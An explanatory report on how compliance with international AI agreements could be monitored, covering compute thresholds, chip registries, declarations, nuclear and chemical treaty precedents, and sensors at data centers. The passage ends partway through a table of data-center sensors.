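# Monitoring compliance with AI agreements through declarations, sensors, inspections and whistleblowers

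## What monitoring has to establish

An agreement to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI) would bind its parties, whether states or companies, to rules such as a ceiling on the computation used to make a model. Each party wants to know what the others are doing, because a party that secretly breaks a rule gains an advantage over those that give something up to keep it. Monitoring means collecting information that bears on whether a party keeps a rule, for instance by metering the power that a data center draws or by interviewing its engineers. Verification means using that information to judge whether the party complies. Enforcement is what the other parties do once they conclude that it does not, which can range from a protest to sanctions.

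In nuclear nonproliferation, separate bodies judge compliance and punish violations. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper led from the research institute RAND, that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies compliance and refers apparent violations to states, chiefly through the UN Security Council. The separation is not perfect. A party that shuts inspectors out leaves them little to judge, and nonproliferation practice can treat the refusal itself as a sign of a violation. Some proposed hardware would also verify and enforce at once, because the chips would not run a forbidden job.

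Writers on AI agreements draw most of their experience from a handful of older regimes:

- IAEA safeguards: states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors check that it stays in peaceful use.
- The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and obliges its members to declare production facilities and open them to inspection.
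- The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987: the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched missiles of intermediate range and let each other's inspectors watch former production sites for thirteen years.
- The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties (START), the first signed in 1991, capped the long-range nuclear weapons of the same two powers, with data exchanges and on-site inspections.
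- The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It is still not in force, but a worldwide network of seismic and other stations already records signs of them.

### Correctness and completeness

Monitoring usually starts from a declaration, a party's formal statement of what it has and where, and what it does. The other parties then need to know whether the declaration is correct (what it contains is true) and complete (it contains everything the rules required).

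A declaration can be incorrect or incomplete. Suppose the operator of a registered data center reports that its 10,000 AI chips were used throughout March to answer customers' queries with an existing model, when they were used to train a new one. That declaration is incorrect. If the operator told the truth about March but left out a second building with another 10,000 chips, the declaration would be incomplete even though everything in it was true.

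Inspectors have a fair chance of catching a false report because they know where the building is. They can meter its power, count its chips, and ask the operator to rerun part of the work to see whether the result is the same. An unreported building has to be found first, which could mean searching the party's whole territory and any other country where it might own or rent chips. If the search finds nothing, that may be because the building doesn't exist or because the party has hidden it well.

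An empty search is stronger evidence of compliance when its detection probability is higher. This is the chance that a monitoring channel (a distinct source of information, such as satellites or insiders) signals a violation if there is one. Suppose a rival government thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a hidden site, and that a year of searching would find such a site half the time. If the search finds nothing and cannot raise false alarms, the chance of a hidden site falls to (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9), or about 5 percent. With a detection probability of 95 percent, it would fall to about half a percent, which would give the government a much stronger basis for giving up a weapon or a technology.

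A false alarm is a signal of a violation where there is none. When violations are rare, false alarms can outnumber true ones even if the false alarm rate is low. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 1,000 sites cheat, and that a monitoring channel catches 90 percent of cheats and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest sites. It would produce nine true alarms and about fifty false ones. An accusation based on such an alarm would usually be wrong, so Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous findings in steps, starting with requests for clarification and only later reaching temporary shutdowns or partial penalties.

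### Four subgoals

Baker and colleagues divide the problem further, into four claims that the verifying side has to check. They adapted the division from a framework the IAEA uses and restrict it to large-scale computing, by which they mean thousands of high-end AI chips running for several months.

- 1.A: Declared uses are accurate. The party really did train the model it says it trained, from the data and code it says it used.
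- 1.B: Declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require. A party may report honestly and still break the rules, for example by declaring training data that contain prohibited biological sequences and hoping that nobody notices.
- 2.A: Declared clusters of chips have no hidden uses. The reported work has to account for all the large-scale work that the chips did.
- 2.B: No hidden clusters exist, either inside known data centers or at sites of their own.

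If all four claims hold, the party has not used large-scale computing to break the rules. The false report about March violates 1.A, because the declared work did not happen, and 2.A, because undeclared work did. The unreported building violates only 2.B, and no amount of metering at the registered site would reveal it.

A party that wants to cheat needs to evade detection under only one of the four subgoals, and it will pick the one where it is least likely to be caught. The detection probability of the whole system is therefore roughly that of its weakest subgoal. If inspectors would catch 90 percent of violations under each of 1.A, 1.B and 2.A but only 20 percent under 2.B, the system's detection probability is about 20 percent. Baker and colleagues give two qualifications. The least observable route may be too expensive, and a party might combine small violations, such as some unreported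 work at a declared site and a small hidden cluster, so that neither is large-scale by itself. To address such combinations, they propose setting the threshold for each subgoal below the threshold in the rule, for instance at half of it.

The paper proposes six layers of mechanisms for meeting the subgoals, from security features in chips to whistleblower programs. It acknowledges that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been stress-tested.

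### Why proposals count chips and computation

A government that wants to prevent dangerous AI can limit the amount of computation that goes into a model, a measurable stand-in for what the model can do. It would rather limit the model's abilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict them before training, the process that sets the numerical parameters on which the model's behavior depends.

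Leading AI chips are easier to count than other inputs because they are expensive, specialized objects, and developers of frontier models (the most capable at a given time) need thousands of them. Baker and colleagues point out that electricity has too many other uses. Data and algorithms take up so little physical space that an inspector could hardly account for them without intrusive searches everywhere.

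The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetical step such as an addition or a multiplication. A training run uses some total number of FLOP, and a chip performs some number of FLOP per second. Since chips differ, proposals convert them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The two measures connect in a simple way:

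training FLOP = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of that capacity in use × seconds

A limit on training can be checked through hardware, because anyone who knows how many chips a party has and how long they ran can put an upper bound on what the party could have trained.

Using computation as a stand-in for ability has a serious weakness, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of about three each year. At that pace, after three years a fixed limit would permit a model as capable as one that needs 27 times the limit today. The agreement has to either lower the limit every year, and monitor smaller and smaller clusters, or restrict research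 too.

### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that regards superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, as a threat to human survival. Their November 2025 paper is a useful test case, even for readers who reject its premise, because it contains a full draft treaty with numbers. They call these numbers best guesses.

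The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. This would be a rollback rather than a freeze, because between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded that figure by mid-2025, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Parties could keep running these older models but could not use more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to report the run beforehand, hand over code and data for review, and use only techniques from an approved list. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission.

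A separate limit on hardware would require any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 at 2025 prices, to be kept in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Parties would have 120 days to find, gather and register all such clusters, and would then update the register at least every 90 days. They would give two weeks' notice before moving AI chips and accept monitoring of the factories that make them. The owner of a declared site would bear the burden of proof, so if the monitors could not satisfy themselves about what the chips were doing, the chips would have to be switched off and stay off.

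A Coalition Technical Body would do the monitoring under an Executive Council, which would at first consist of only the United States and China, each with a veto. Every training run in the supervised band would require inspectors from both countries to be physically present and to approve it in writing before it began. Both governments would also continue their own intelligence work, and the draft provides for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. The draft thus combines the two older models, an international agency like the IAEA and two rivals checking each other as under INF and START. It would also restrict research on AI methods. Chip counting would detect little of this research, so the draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to monitor it.

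The figure of 16 chips comes from the equation above. Sixteen H100s running at half their capacity with 8-bit numbers, which are about twice as fast to process as 16-bit ones, need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. An owner could therefore cross the lower threshold undetected, but reaching the upper one would be impractical. The table scales this calculation in proportion to cluster size, which slightly overstates the performance of the largest clusters, and includes Scher and colleagues' views on finding a site of each size.

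| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Chance of finding an undeclared site |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 3 hours | hard to hide |
| 10,000 | about 28 hours | intelligence services can probably locate it |
| 1,000 | about 12 days | unclear |
| 100 | about 4 months | quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | about 2 years | likely to be challenging |

The right-hand column contains estimates based on informed judgment, not measurements. If they are roughly right, the 1,000-chip cluster is the main problem. At the same price per chip, it would cost about $30 million, which is little for a state, and it could complete a forbidden run in under two weeks, but its detection is listed as uncertain in that column. Baker and colleagues worked out their subgoals and mechanisms for "thousands" of chips, so the draft relies on subgoal 2.B at a smaller scale than their analysis was meant to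 support.

### What exists in November 2026

No agreement like the MIRI draft is in force, and MIRI writes that the political will for it does not yet exist. Some domestic laws require AI developers to report to a regulator, but these laws create no obligations between states. The international agreements and voluntary commitments that governments and companies have made are recent and limited.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. The one-page text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, describes four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, a team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor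 or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports.

Under the accord's monitoring terms, an outside auditor assesses whether a company's own controls work as the company intends. The auditor has no common limit to check against, and none of the four layers requires a company to show the findings to the government or to the other signatories. Kumari adds in *US AI accord* that the signatories did not agree on a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method.

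In *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (Homeland Security Newswire), a former official of the US committee that reviews foreign investments judged the accord by the legal standard for that committee's own agreements with companies. Those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The official found that the accord failed this standard, partly because the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. Near its end, the accord states more firmly that the companies are committed to doing so, but this creates no legal duty.

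Two other American measures bear on monitoring. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government examines frontier models before release, and in October he created an interagency Super Intelligence Force that is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The pre-release scheme comes closer to outside monitoring than the accord does, since the company does not pay the examiner. But companies need not take part, and outsiders cannot easily judge the scheme because the White House settled matters with the leading companies in private in August, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

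In September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the United States and China that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange good practice in testing models before release and had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). Such alerts are unverified declarations. Each government chooses what to report, and Bessent mentioned no way for the other to find out what it left out.

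The latest commitment came from Trump and Xi Jinping's meeting in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account is more general and says that Xi called for coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Neither account describes a way to verify compliance. Counting chips would not verify it, because a rule about who gives the order to fire concerns procedures inside a military command, and the software involved may run on very little hardware. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

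## Declarations

An agreement that requires declarations specifies what each one must cover, when it is due and who receives it. Filing a false or incomplete declaration is itself a violation, even if the party has complied with the rest of the agreement. By contrast, an AI company that publishes a voluntary transparency report on its safety testing chooses the topics and the date, and it breaks no rule by leaving out a data center. Readers may learn a lot from such a report, but they can't conclude anything from its omissions.

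### The objection that a cheat will lie

A state that intends to train a forbidden model will leave the site off its list of declared sites. Whether these lists are worth collecting therefore depends on what else other states can see.

Suppose satellite analysts identify 200 buildings in a country that look like large data centers. If the country has declared nothing, any of the 200 may be lawful, and the analysts have no reason to suspect one more than another. If the country has declared 190 of them, ten remain. Either each of those ten is something else, which the government could show, or the government has broken the agreement by not declaring it. The accusers do not have to prove what the chips inside were computing, which would be much harder.

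A party that lies about quantities also has to keep its later declarations consistent with the lie. If it reports 40,000 chips in January when it has 50,000, it must leave the other 10,000 out of every later report, and the seller's records and the power bills must also match the false figure. As a result, more people know that the party keeps false records alongside the real ones.

A careful cheat will declare everything its rivals can already see and omit only what they can't. If rivals do spot something undeclared, the requirement to declare it makes their accusation more likely to hold up, but it does little to help them spot it. Honest declarations also contain mistakes, so a cheat that is caught can claim the omission was one.

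### New START's data exchanges

New START, the US-Russian successor to the START treaties, took effect in 2011. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers in total, as *After New START* (2026) recounts. To check the caps, the two governments kept a shared set of books:

1. Each side handed over a database of its missiles, launchers and bombers, with numbers, types and locations. Every missile and bomber had its own identifier.
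2. Twice a year, each side sent the whole database again with current figures.
3. In between, each side notified the other of changes, in most cases within five days. It reported when a missile moved to another base, for example, or when a crew destroyed a launcher.
4. Inspectors made up to 18 visits a year and compared what they found with the latest entries.

To go undetected, a false entry therefore had to match the previous database, every notification since, and whatever an inspector might read off a missile. By early 2023 the two sides had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, which they routinely used to explain movements that satellites would otherwise have shown without context.

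Data exchanges under New START stopped in 2023, three years before the treaty ended. Russia halted them along with inspections, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), although both governments said they would keep to the treaty's limits. The United States then withheld its own data in response, and American officials soon became less sure of Russian numbers. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, whereas *After New START* reports that US officials said Moscow stayed below the limits to the end. Without data exchanges and inspections, the two sides had no declared figure to check and no agreed way to resolve a dispute over a small excess.

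New START expired on February 5, 2026, and the duty to exchange data and accept inspections lapsed with it (Straight Arrow News, *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*). In September 2025, Russia had offered to respect the main limits for another year, but without verification. Trump declined, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026), and within hours of the expiry he called for a new treaty instead (Sasipornkarn, *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START*, 2026). Six months later, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) described the two countries as living without arms control and Washington as unwilling to hold talks under current conditions.

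On November 19, Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*), but such a statement does not oblige anyone to hand over a database. Declarations under an AI agreement could also stop quickly when relations sour, which is when each side most wants them.

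### Nuclear material accountancy

A missile is a single object with a number on it. Nuclear material can be powder, liquid or scrap, so the IAEA has to weigh and sample it. Inspectors check a state's accounts at each facility, as Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes. The check works like a shop's annual stocktaking:

expected stock = opening stock + receipts − shipments

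material unaccounted for = expected stock − physical count

Receipts here include material the facility produced, and shipments include known losses. If a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 460 kg, it should have 340 kg left. If the count finds 337 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for. Somebody may have taken them, they may be stuck in pipes, or the instruments may be slightly inaccurate.

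The agency therefore has to know how large an innocent difference could be. If measurement errors have a standard deviation of σ, an alarm set at 1.65σ will go off falsely about 5 percent of the time, and a real loss must be about 3.3σ to have a 95 percent chance of being caught. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb, so the plant would need a σ of no more than 2.4 kg to detect a loss of that size reliably. A small plant might manage this. A large reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kg a year with an error of 1 percent has a σ of 80 kg. Its yearly balance would reliably expose a loss only if it reached about 264 kg, or 33 times the bomb quantity. The agency partly compensates with seals, cameras and more frequent balances.

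Large discrepancies can have mostly innocent explanations. In 2003 Japan's government disclosed that its Tokai reprocessing plant had about 206 kg less plutonium than its records implied after 25 years of operation. Further review reduced the gap to 59 kg, largely by correcting estimates of how much plutonium had gone into waste or decayed.

Inspectors also cannot tell from balanced accounts at a declared plant whether a state is making plutonium in a secret reactor, because plutonium that is never recorded does not affect the balance. Baker finds that the older IAEA system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although in each case the weapons program was discovered or ended before it had produced a weapon.

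### Chemical declarations

The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a one-time declaration of weapons with yearly declarations by industry. Within 30 days of joining, a state must tell the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) what chemical weapons it has, where they are, and which facilities have produced them since 1946. It also submits a plan for destroying them. Inspectors check the stocks against the declaration and watch the destruction.

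The industrial declarations cover chemicals that have lawful uses but could also go into a weapon. The convention sorts these chemicals into schedules and sets higher declaration thresholds for those that are less dangerous and more common. The threshold is one tonne a year for some Schedule 2 chemicals and 30 tonnes a year for Schedule 3 chemicals. Governments collect figures from their companies and report the plants' activities for the past year and planned activities for the next.

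States also report their imports and exports of scheduled chemicals, so the OPCW can compare two declarations of the same shipment. If the exporter reports 50 tonnes and the importer 30, at least one of them is wrong. Many mismatches have ordinary causes, such as different customs codes or a shipment that left in one year and arrived in the next, but the comparison can still reveal an omission without a site visit. An AI agreement could use the same method, since every AI chip has a seller and a buyer.

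### Completeness in South Africa and Syria

South Africa built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. That October it gave the IAEA an initial inventory of its nuclear material. The inventory did not mention the weapons, whose uranium South Africa had already melted down, and President F. W. de Klerk revealed them only in March 1993. By then, the IAEA's members had asked the agency to verify that the inventory was complete. This was much harder than checking that it was correct, because the inspectors needed to know how much highly enriched uranium the country had ever made.

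Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency reconstructed the history of South Africa's pilot enrichment plant, which had run for over a decade. The uranium-235 in the natural uranium fed into the plant had to equal the uranium-235 in the enriched product plus the uranium-235 left in the waste. The first calculation did not balance, and it suggested that the plant could have made more weapons-grade uranium than South Africa had declared. South Africa opened its operating records, let inspectors visit sites beyond those it had declared, and made former staff available. After further work on the waste and the plant's operating history, the agency reported in 1993 that the declared amounts were consistent with what the plant could have produced.

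The evidence was consistent with South Africa's declaration but could not prove it complete. Errors in old waste measurements meant that some undeclared material could have existed, and the IAEA did not formally conclude that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use until 2010. South Africa was nearly the best case an inspector could hope for, since its government had given up its weapons by choice and gained from being believed.

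Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. In 2014 the OPCW set up a team to look into gaps in the declaration. Syria amended it well over a dozen times, adding among other things research sites and a facility for making the poison ricin. Some amendments came after inspectors found traces of chemicals that were inconsistent with the earlier version.

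In April 2017, after Syria's declared stocks were gone, a sarin attack killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government. By the end of 2024, the OPCW team had raised 26 issues with the declaration and resolved seven. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell that December, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the program, several times the number Syria had declared.

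The Syrian declaration led to the destruction of 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and gave inspectors something to check their samples against. But Syria could answer each contradiction with another amendment, and the process went on for eleven years. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's membership rights in 2021, while Russia shielded Syria in the UN Security Council.

An AI agreement would need a rule for corrections to declarations. One option is to let parties make them freely for a few months, then treat any large addition as a suspected violation, especially if somebody else has already found the site. The MIRI draft's 120 days for registering existing clusters could serve as the correction period, but the draft would then need to specify how to treat clusters declared later.

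### Chip registries and notice of training runs

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven included a registry of chip locations, five included regular reports on how parties use their computing power, and four required an authority's approval before training.

A useful registry would give each chip's serial number, type, owner and location, and state whether it is installed, in storage, broken or in transit. It also needs a rule for which chips to include. Scher and colleagues include any group of chips that together exceed 16 H100-equivalents in either speed or memory, if the chips are in the same place, are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on a task. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building would have to go on the register. So would a slow group with a lot of memory,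 because memory is valuable for training spread over several small sites.

Companies and armed forces might object to disclosing where their data centers are. Baker points out that nearly all states have agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. The registry is more likely to cause difficulty through what it reveals about customers and plans.

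Before starting a training run, a developer would also declare which cluster it will use, the start date and the planned amount of computation. If it announces a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP on 1,000 H100s, the run should take just under six days under the assumptions behind the MIRI table (8-bit numbers and half of the chips' capacity). If the cluster is busy for twelve days, the developer has to explain the other six. A notice sent after the run would be much weaker, because the developer could adjust its account to match what the meters had recorded.

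Plans change when runs crash or when researchers extend runs with good results. Developers would therefore need to update the notice, and reviewers would have to look for developers whose changes always go in the same direction.

### A chip balance

The IAEA's formula carries over to chips with little change:

expected chips = opening stock + deliveries − transfers out − retired chips

No government publishes such a balance. The closest equivalent comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that uses company accounts and analysts' reports to estimate who owns the world's leading AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use its data to report that 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips have a traceable owner.

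Those figures almost certainly measure computing capacity and not physical chips. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google's holdings are equivalent to about 5 million H100s and make up roughly a quarter of the world total, which gives a total near 20 million H100-equivalents. The number of actual chips will be different, since one of Google's newest chips has the capacity of about 2.3 H100s. With that correction, the balance looks like this:

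| Owners, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Named companies | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Customers in China, as a group | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Other | 3.36 million | 17% |
| Total sold | 20.2 million | 100% |

Five firms, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 percent of the computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says the "other" row includes smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, national laboratories, businesses that buy their own chips, and projects backed by governments outside the United States. Koopmanschap and Barten think that more work could trace much of the remainder and leave about a million unaccounted for, which they take as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster.

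The ceiling holds only if the named owners are honest. Knowing who owns the chips is not enough to locate them, and Epoch AI had identified the buildings for only about 15 percent of world capacity. A government that ran a secret project with one of its large companies could use chips from the first row of the table.

An error of 1 percent in the total would be about 200,000 H100-equivalents, twice the largest facility that Koopmanschap and Barten consider. On the same assumptions as before, a cluster of 200,000 would exceed the MIRI draft's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under an hour and a half and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about six days. An error of 1 percent in the Chinese row alone would be about 11,000 H100-equivalents.

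Epoch AI's estimates are far less precise than that, and it does not claim otherwise. In most of the 90 percent intervals in its *AI Chip Sales*, the upper bound is about twice the lower. The interval for Google's own chips is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a range of 1.4 million, which is seven times the 1 percent error. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that companies rarely reveal what they buy, so the researchers take the share of revenue that Nvidia says comes from its biggest customers and divide it among them using analysts' estimates and each company's capital spending.

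Some of the gaps come from timing and definitions. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* records chips when the maker books the sale, which may be when they reach a server assembler, and installation can take months more. By one Epoch AI estimate, companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 but were running only 16 million, assuming chips take three months to go into service. A cheater could therefore declare many chips as "in transit" without raising suspicion. The data also include retired chips, omit smaller manufacturers, and assign rented chips to the cloud company rather than the AI developer that uses them.

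Ordinary bookkeeping mistakes also matter. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Epoch AI found it had failed to subtract some of Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" category, which had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten cite material from May, so their total probably includes the correction. On April 30 Epoch AI also added a separate estimate of chips smuggled into China.

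A mandatory registry should do much better than this, because chips come in whole units with serial numbers. If Nvidia reports the serial numbers of the chips it sold and buyers report those they received, comparing the lists identifies each missing chip and its last known holder. Counting chips involves no instrument error, unlike measuring plutonium, and inspectors can look for the missing ones.

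Verifying the opening stock is harder, as it was in South Africa. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if an agreement tracks every new chip from the factory, parties need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. This search is easier for AI chips than for uranium because sales have grown so fast that the last two years of deliveries make up most of the world's computing capacity. Investigators would mainly need recent sales records, most of which are held by a few manufacturers.

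### What developers must declare today

The laws now in force or about to take effect require much less than this. They mostly cover the risks of models and contain little about chips.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026, and covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must publish a "transparency report" on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessment of catastrophic risks in the report and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must separately publish the framework they follow to manage such risks. The transparency report has much in common with a declaration, because the law prescribes its contents and penalizes false statements about catastrophic risk.

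Other reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. Normally every three months, large developers also send summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models inside the company. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the law does not require an independent audit or give the office inspectors to send into data centers, so a false report is likely to be discovered only through an accident, a lawsuit or an employee.

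New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. After amendments, it resembles California's law and has the same thresholds for computation and revenue, but developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and large developers must register with that office. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations. The office can make rules, so it could in time demand more detail than California does. Like California's law, the act does not provide for regular inspections.

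The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring advance notice of training. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model's training passing 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold, or of learning that it will. Since companies plan their computing budgets ahead, the notice can come due before training ends. The developer must also document the computation and energy used and give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. Developers of models this large must also report serious incidents.

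To check what it receives, the Commission can demand further documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a developer does not report a large model, the Commission can apply the same rules to it on its own initiative. This helps fill gaps in the declarations, but the Commission must first learn that the model exists, and a developer that never offers its model in the EU has no duty to report it.

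None of the three laws requires a company to declare how many chips it has. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 did tell companies to report the location and total capacity of any computing cluster above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s working with 16-bit numbers. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

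## Sensors installed at declared sites

An agreed sensor is a measuring device installed on one party's territory, with that party's consent, that sends its readings to another party or to an inspectorate. One example is a power meter on the main cable of a registered data center. The declaration gives monitors a location for the meter and a figure to compare its readings with. A state needs no permission to run satellites and other sensors on its own, and it can keep their design and data secret. An agreed sensor can be much closer to the activity, but it sits in a building that the monitored party controls, and that party will want to examine it before allowing it to be installed.

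The monitors worry that the host will alter a sensor's readings, while the host worries that the sensor will collect more than agreed. A digital signature helps with both problems. The sensor computes a short code from each reading and a secret key, and sends the code with the reading. The host can read everything that leaves the building, but if it changes a reading, the code no longer matches. A signature doesn't protect against interference with what reaches the sensor, so the monitors also need seals, cameras and occasional visits.

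### Seals and cameras in nuclear plants

IAEA inspectors cannot recount a plant's nuclear material every week, so they count it once, seal the container or room, and point a camera at it. As long as the seal is intact and the pictures show nothing unusual, they keep relying on the original count. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge.

A seal shows whether a container has been opened, but does not stop anyone from opening it. The agency's traditional metal seal is a small cap that closes around the ends of a wire. Technicians photograph the random scratches inside the cap before it goes out and check them against the photograph when inspectors bring the cap back, so a forger would have to reproduce the scratches. Electronic seals send pulses of light around a loop of optical fiber and log the time whenever the loop opens or closes.

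The agency sets each camera to take pictures at intervals shorter than the time needed to remove the material. If lifting a cask of spent fuel out of a storage pond takes at least 40 minutes, a camera that takes a picture every ten minutes will photograph the operation about four times. The camera digitally signs its pictures, has a battery in case the power fails, and sits in a housing designed to show whether anyone has tampered with it. At many plants, cameras and electronic seals also send their data to the agency over an encrypted connection, so analysts can notice a failed camera before the next visit.

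All of this depends on the host country's continued consent. In February 2021 Iran stopped giving the IAEA the recordings from cameras that monitored its production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. For a while it let the cameras run and kept the recordings itself. In June 2022 it removed 27 cameras. The agency later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about how many centrifuges Iran had. The agency knew immediately that it could no longer monitor production, which gave other governments some warning, but new cameras could not have shown what Iran had produced in the missing months.

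### The test-ban treaty's monitoring network

The International Monitoring System of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is the largest network of agreed sensors. The treaty provides for 337 facilities worldwide, and its organization in Vienna has certified a little over 300 of them.

| Type | Planned number | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic stations | 170 | vibrations in the ground |
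| Infrasound stations | 60 | very low-pitched sound in the air |
| Hydroacoustic stations | 11 | sound in the oceans |
| Radionuclide stations | 80 | radioactive particles, and at half of them also gases such as xenon |
| Laboratories | 16 | radioactivity in samples from the stations |

The host country normally operates each station. The station signs its data and sends them to Vienna, where analysts combine signals from several stations to work out where and when an event happened. Member states can get the raw data as well as the analysis, so a government that distrusts the organization's conclusions can have its own scientists repeat the work.

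The network recorded all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. More than 20 seismic stations detected the first, a weak explosion of about magnitude 4, when the network was little more than half built. Two weeks later, a station in northern Canada detected xenon that fitted a release from the test site. The seismic signal had shown an explosion, and the gas indicated that it was nuclear. The network recorded the 2009 test at 61 seismic stations but found no radioactive gas. It recorded the 2013 test at 94 stations and detected xenon in Japan 55 days later.

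North Korea had not signed the treaty and hosted no stations, but the network could still detect its nuclear tests because seismic waves and gases cross borders. Training an AI model sends no comparable signal around the world, so a sensor for AI has to be close to the chips and covers only the sites where somebody has installed it.

In August 2019, days after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile range, several of the network's radionuclide stations in Russia stopped transmitting. A Russian official pointed out that sending the data was voluntary because the treaty was not in force. An AI agreement would need to require transmission and specify how long an outage may last before it counts as a violation.

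### What a data center could host

Proposals for AI agreements include four main kinds of sensor. Those that reveal more to the monitors are generally harder for a host to accept.

| Sensor | What the monitors could infer | Secrets at risk | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power meters and other analog sensors | kind of work, and roughly how much | workload patterns; detailed recordings can also expose a model's design | laboratory tests on single chips, simulations of whole sites |
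| Network taps | whether traffic matches the declared work | models, code and customers' data, unless the device conceals them | designs and software simulations |
| Functions built into chips | which software and model ran | potentially everything on the chip | in commercial use, but unsuited to the largest models or to hostile states |
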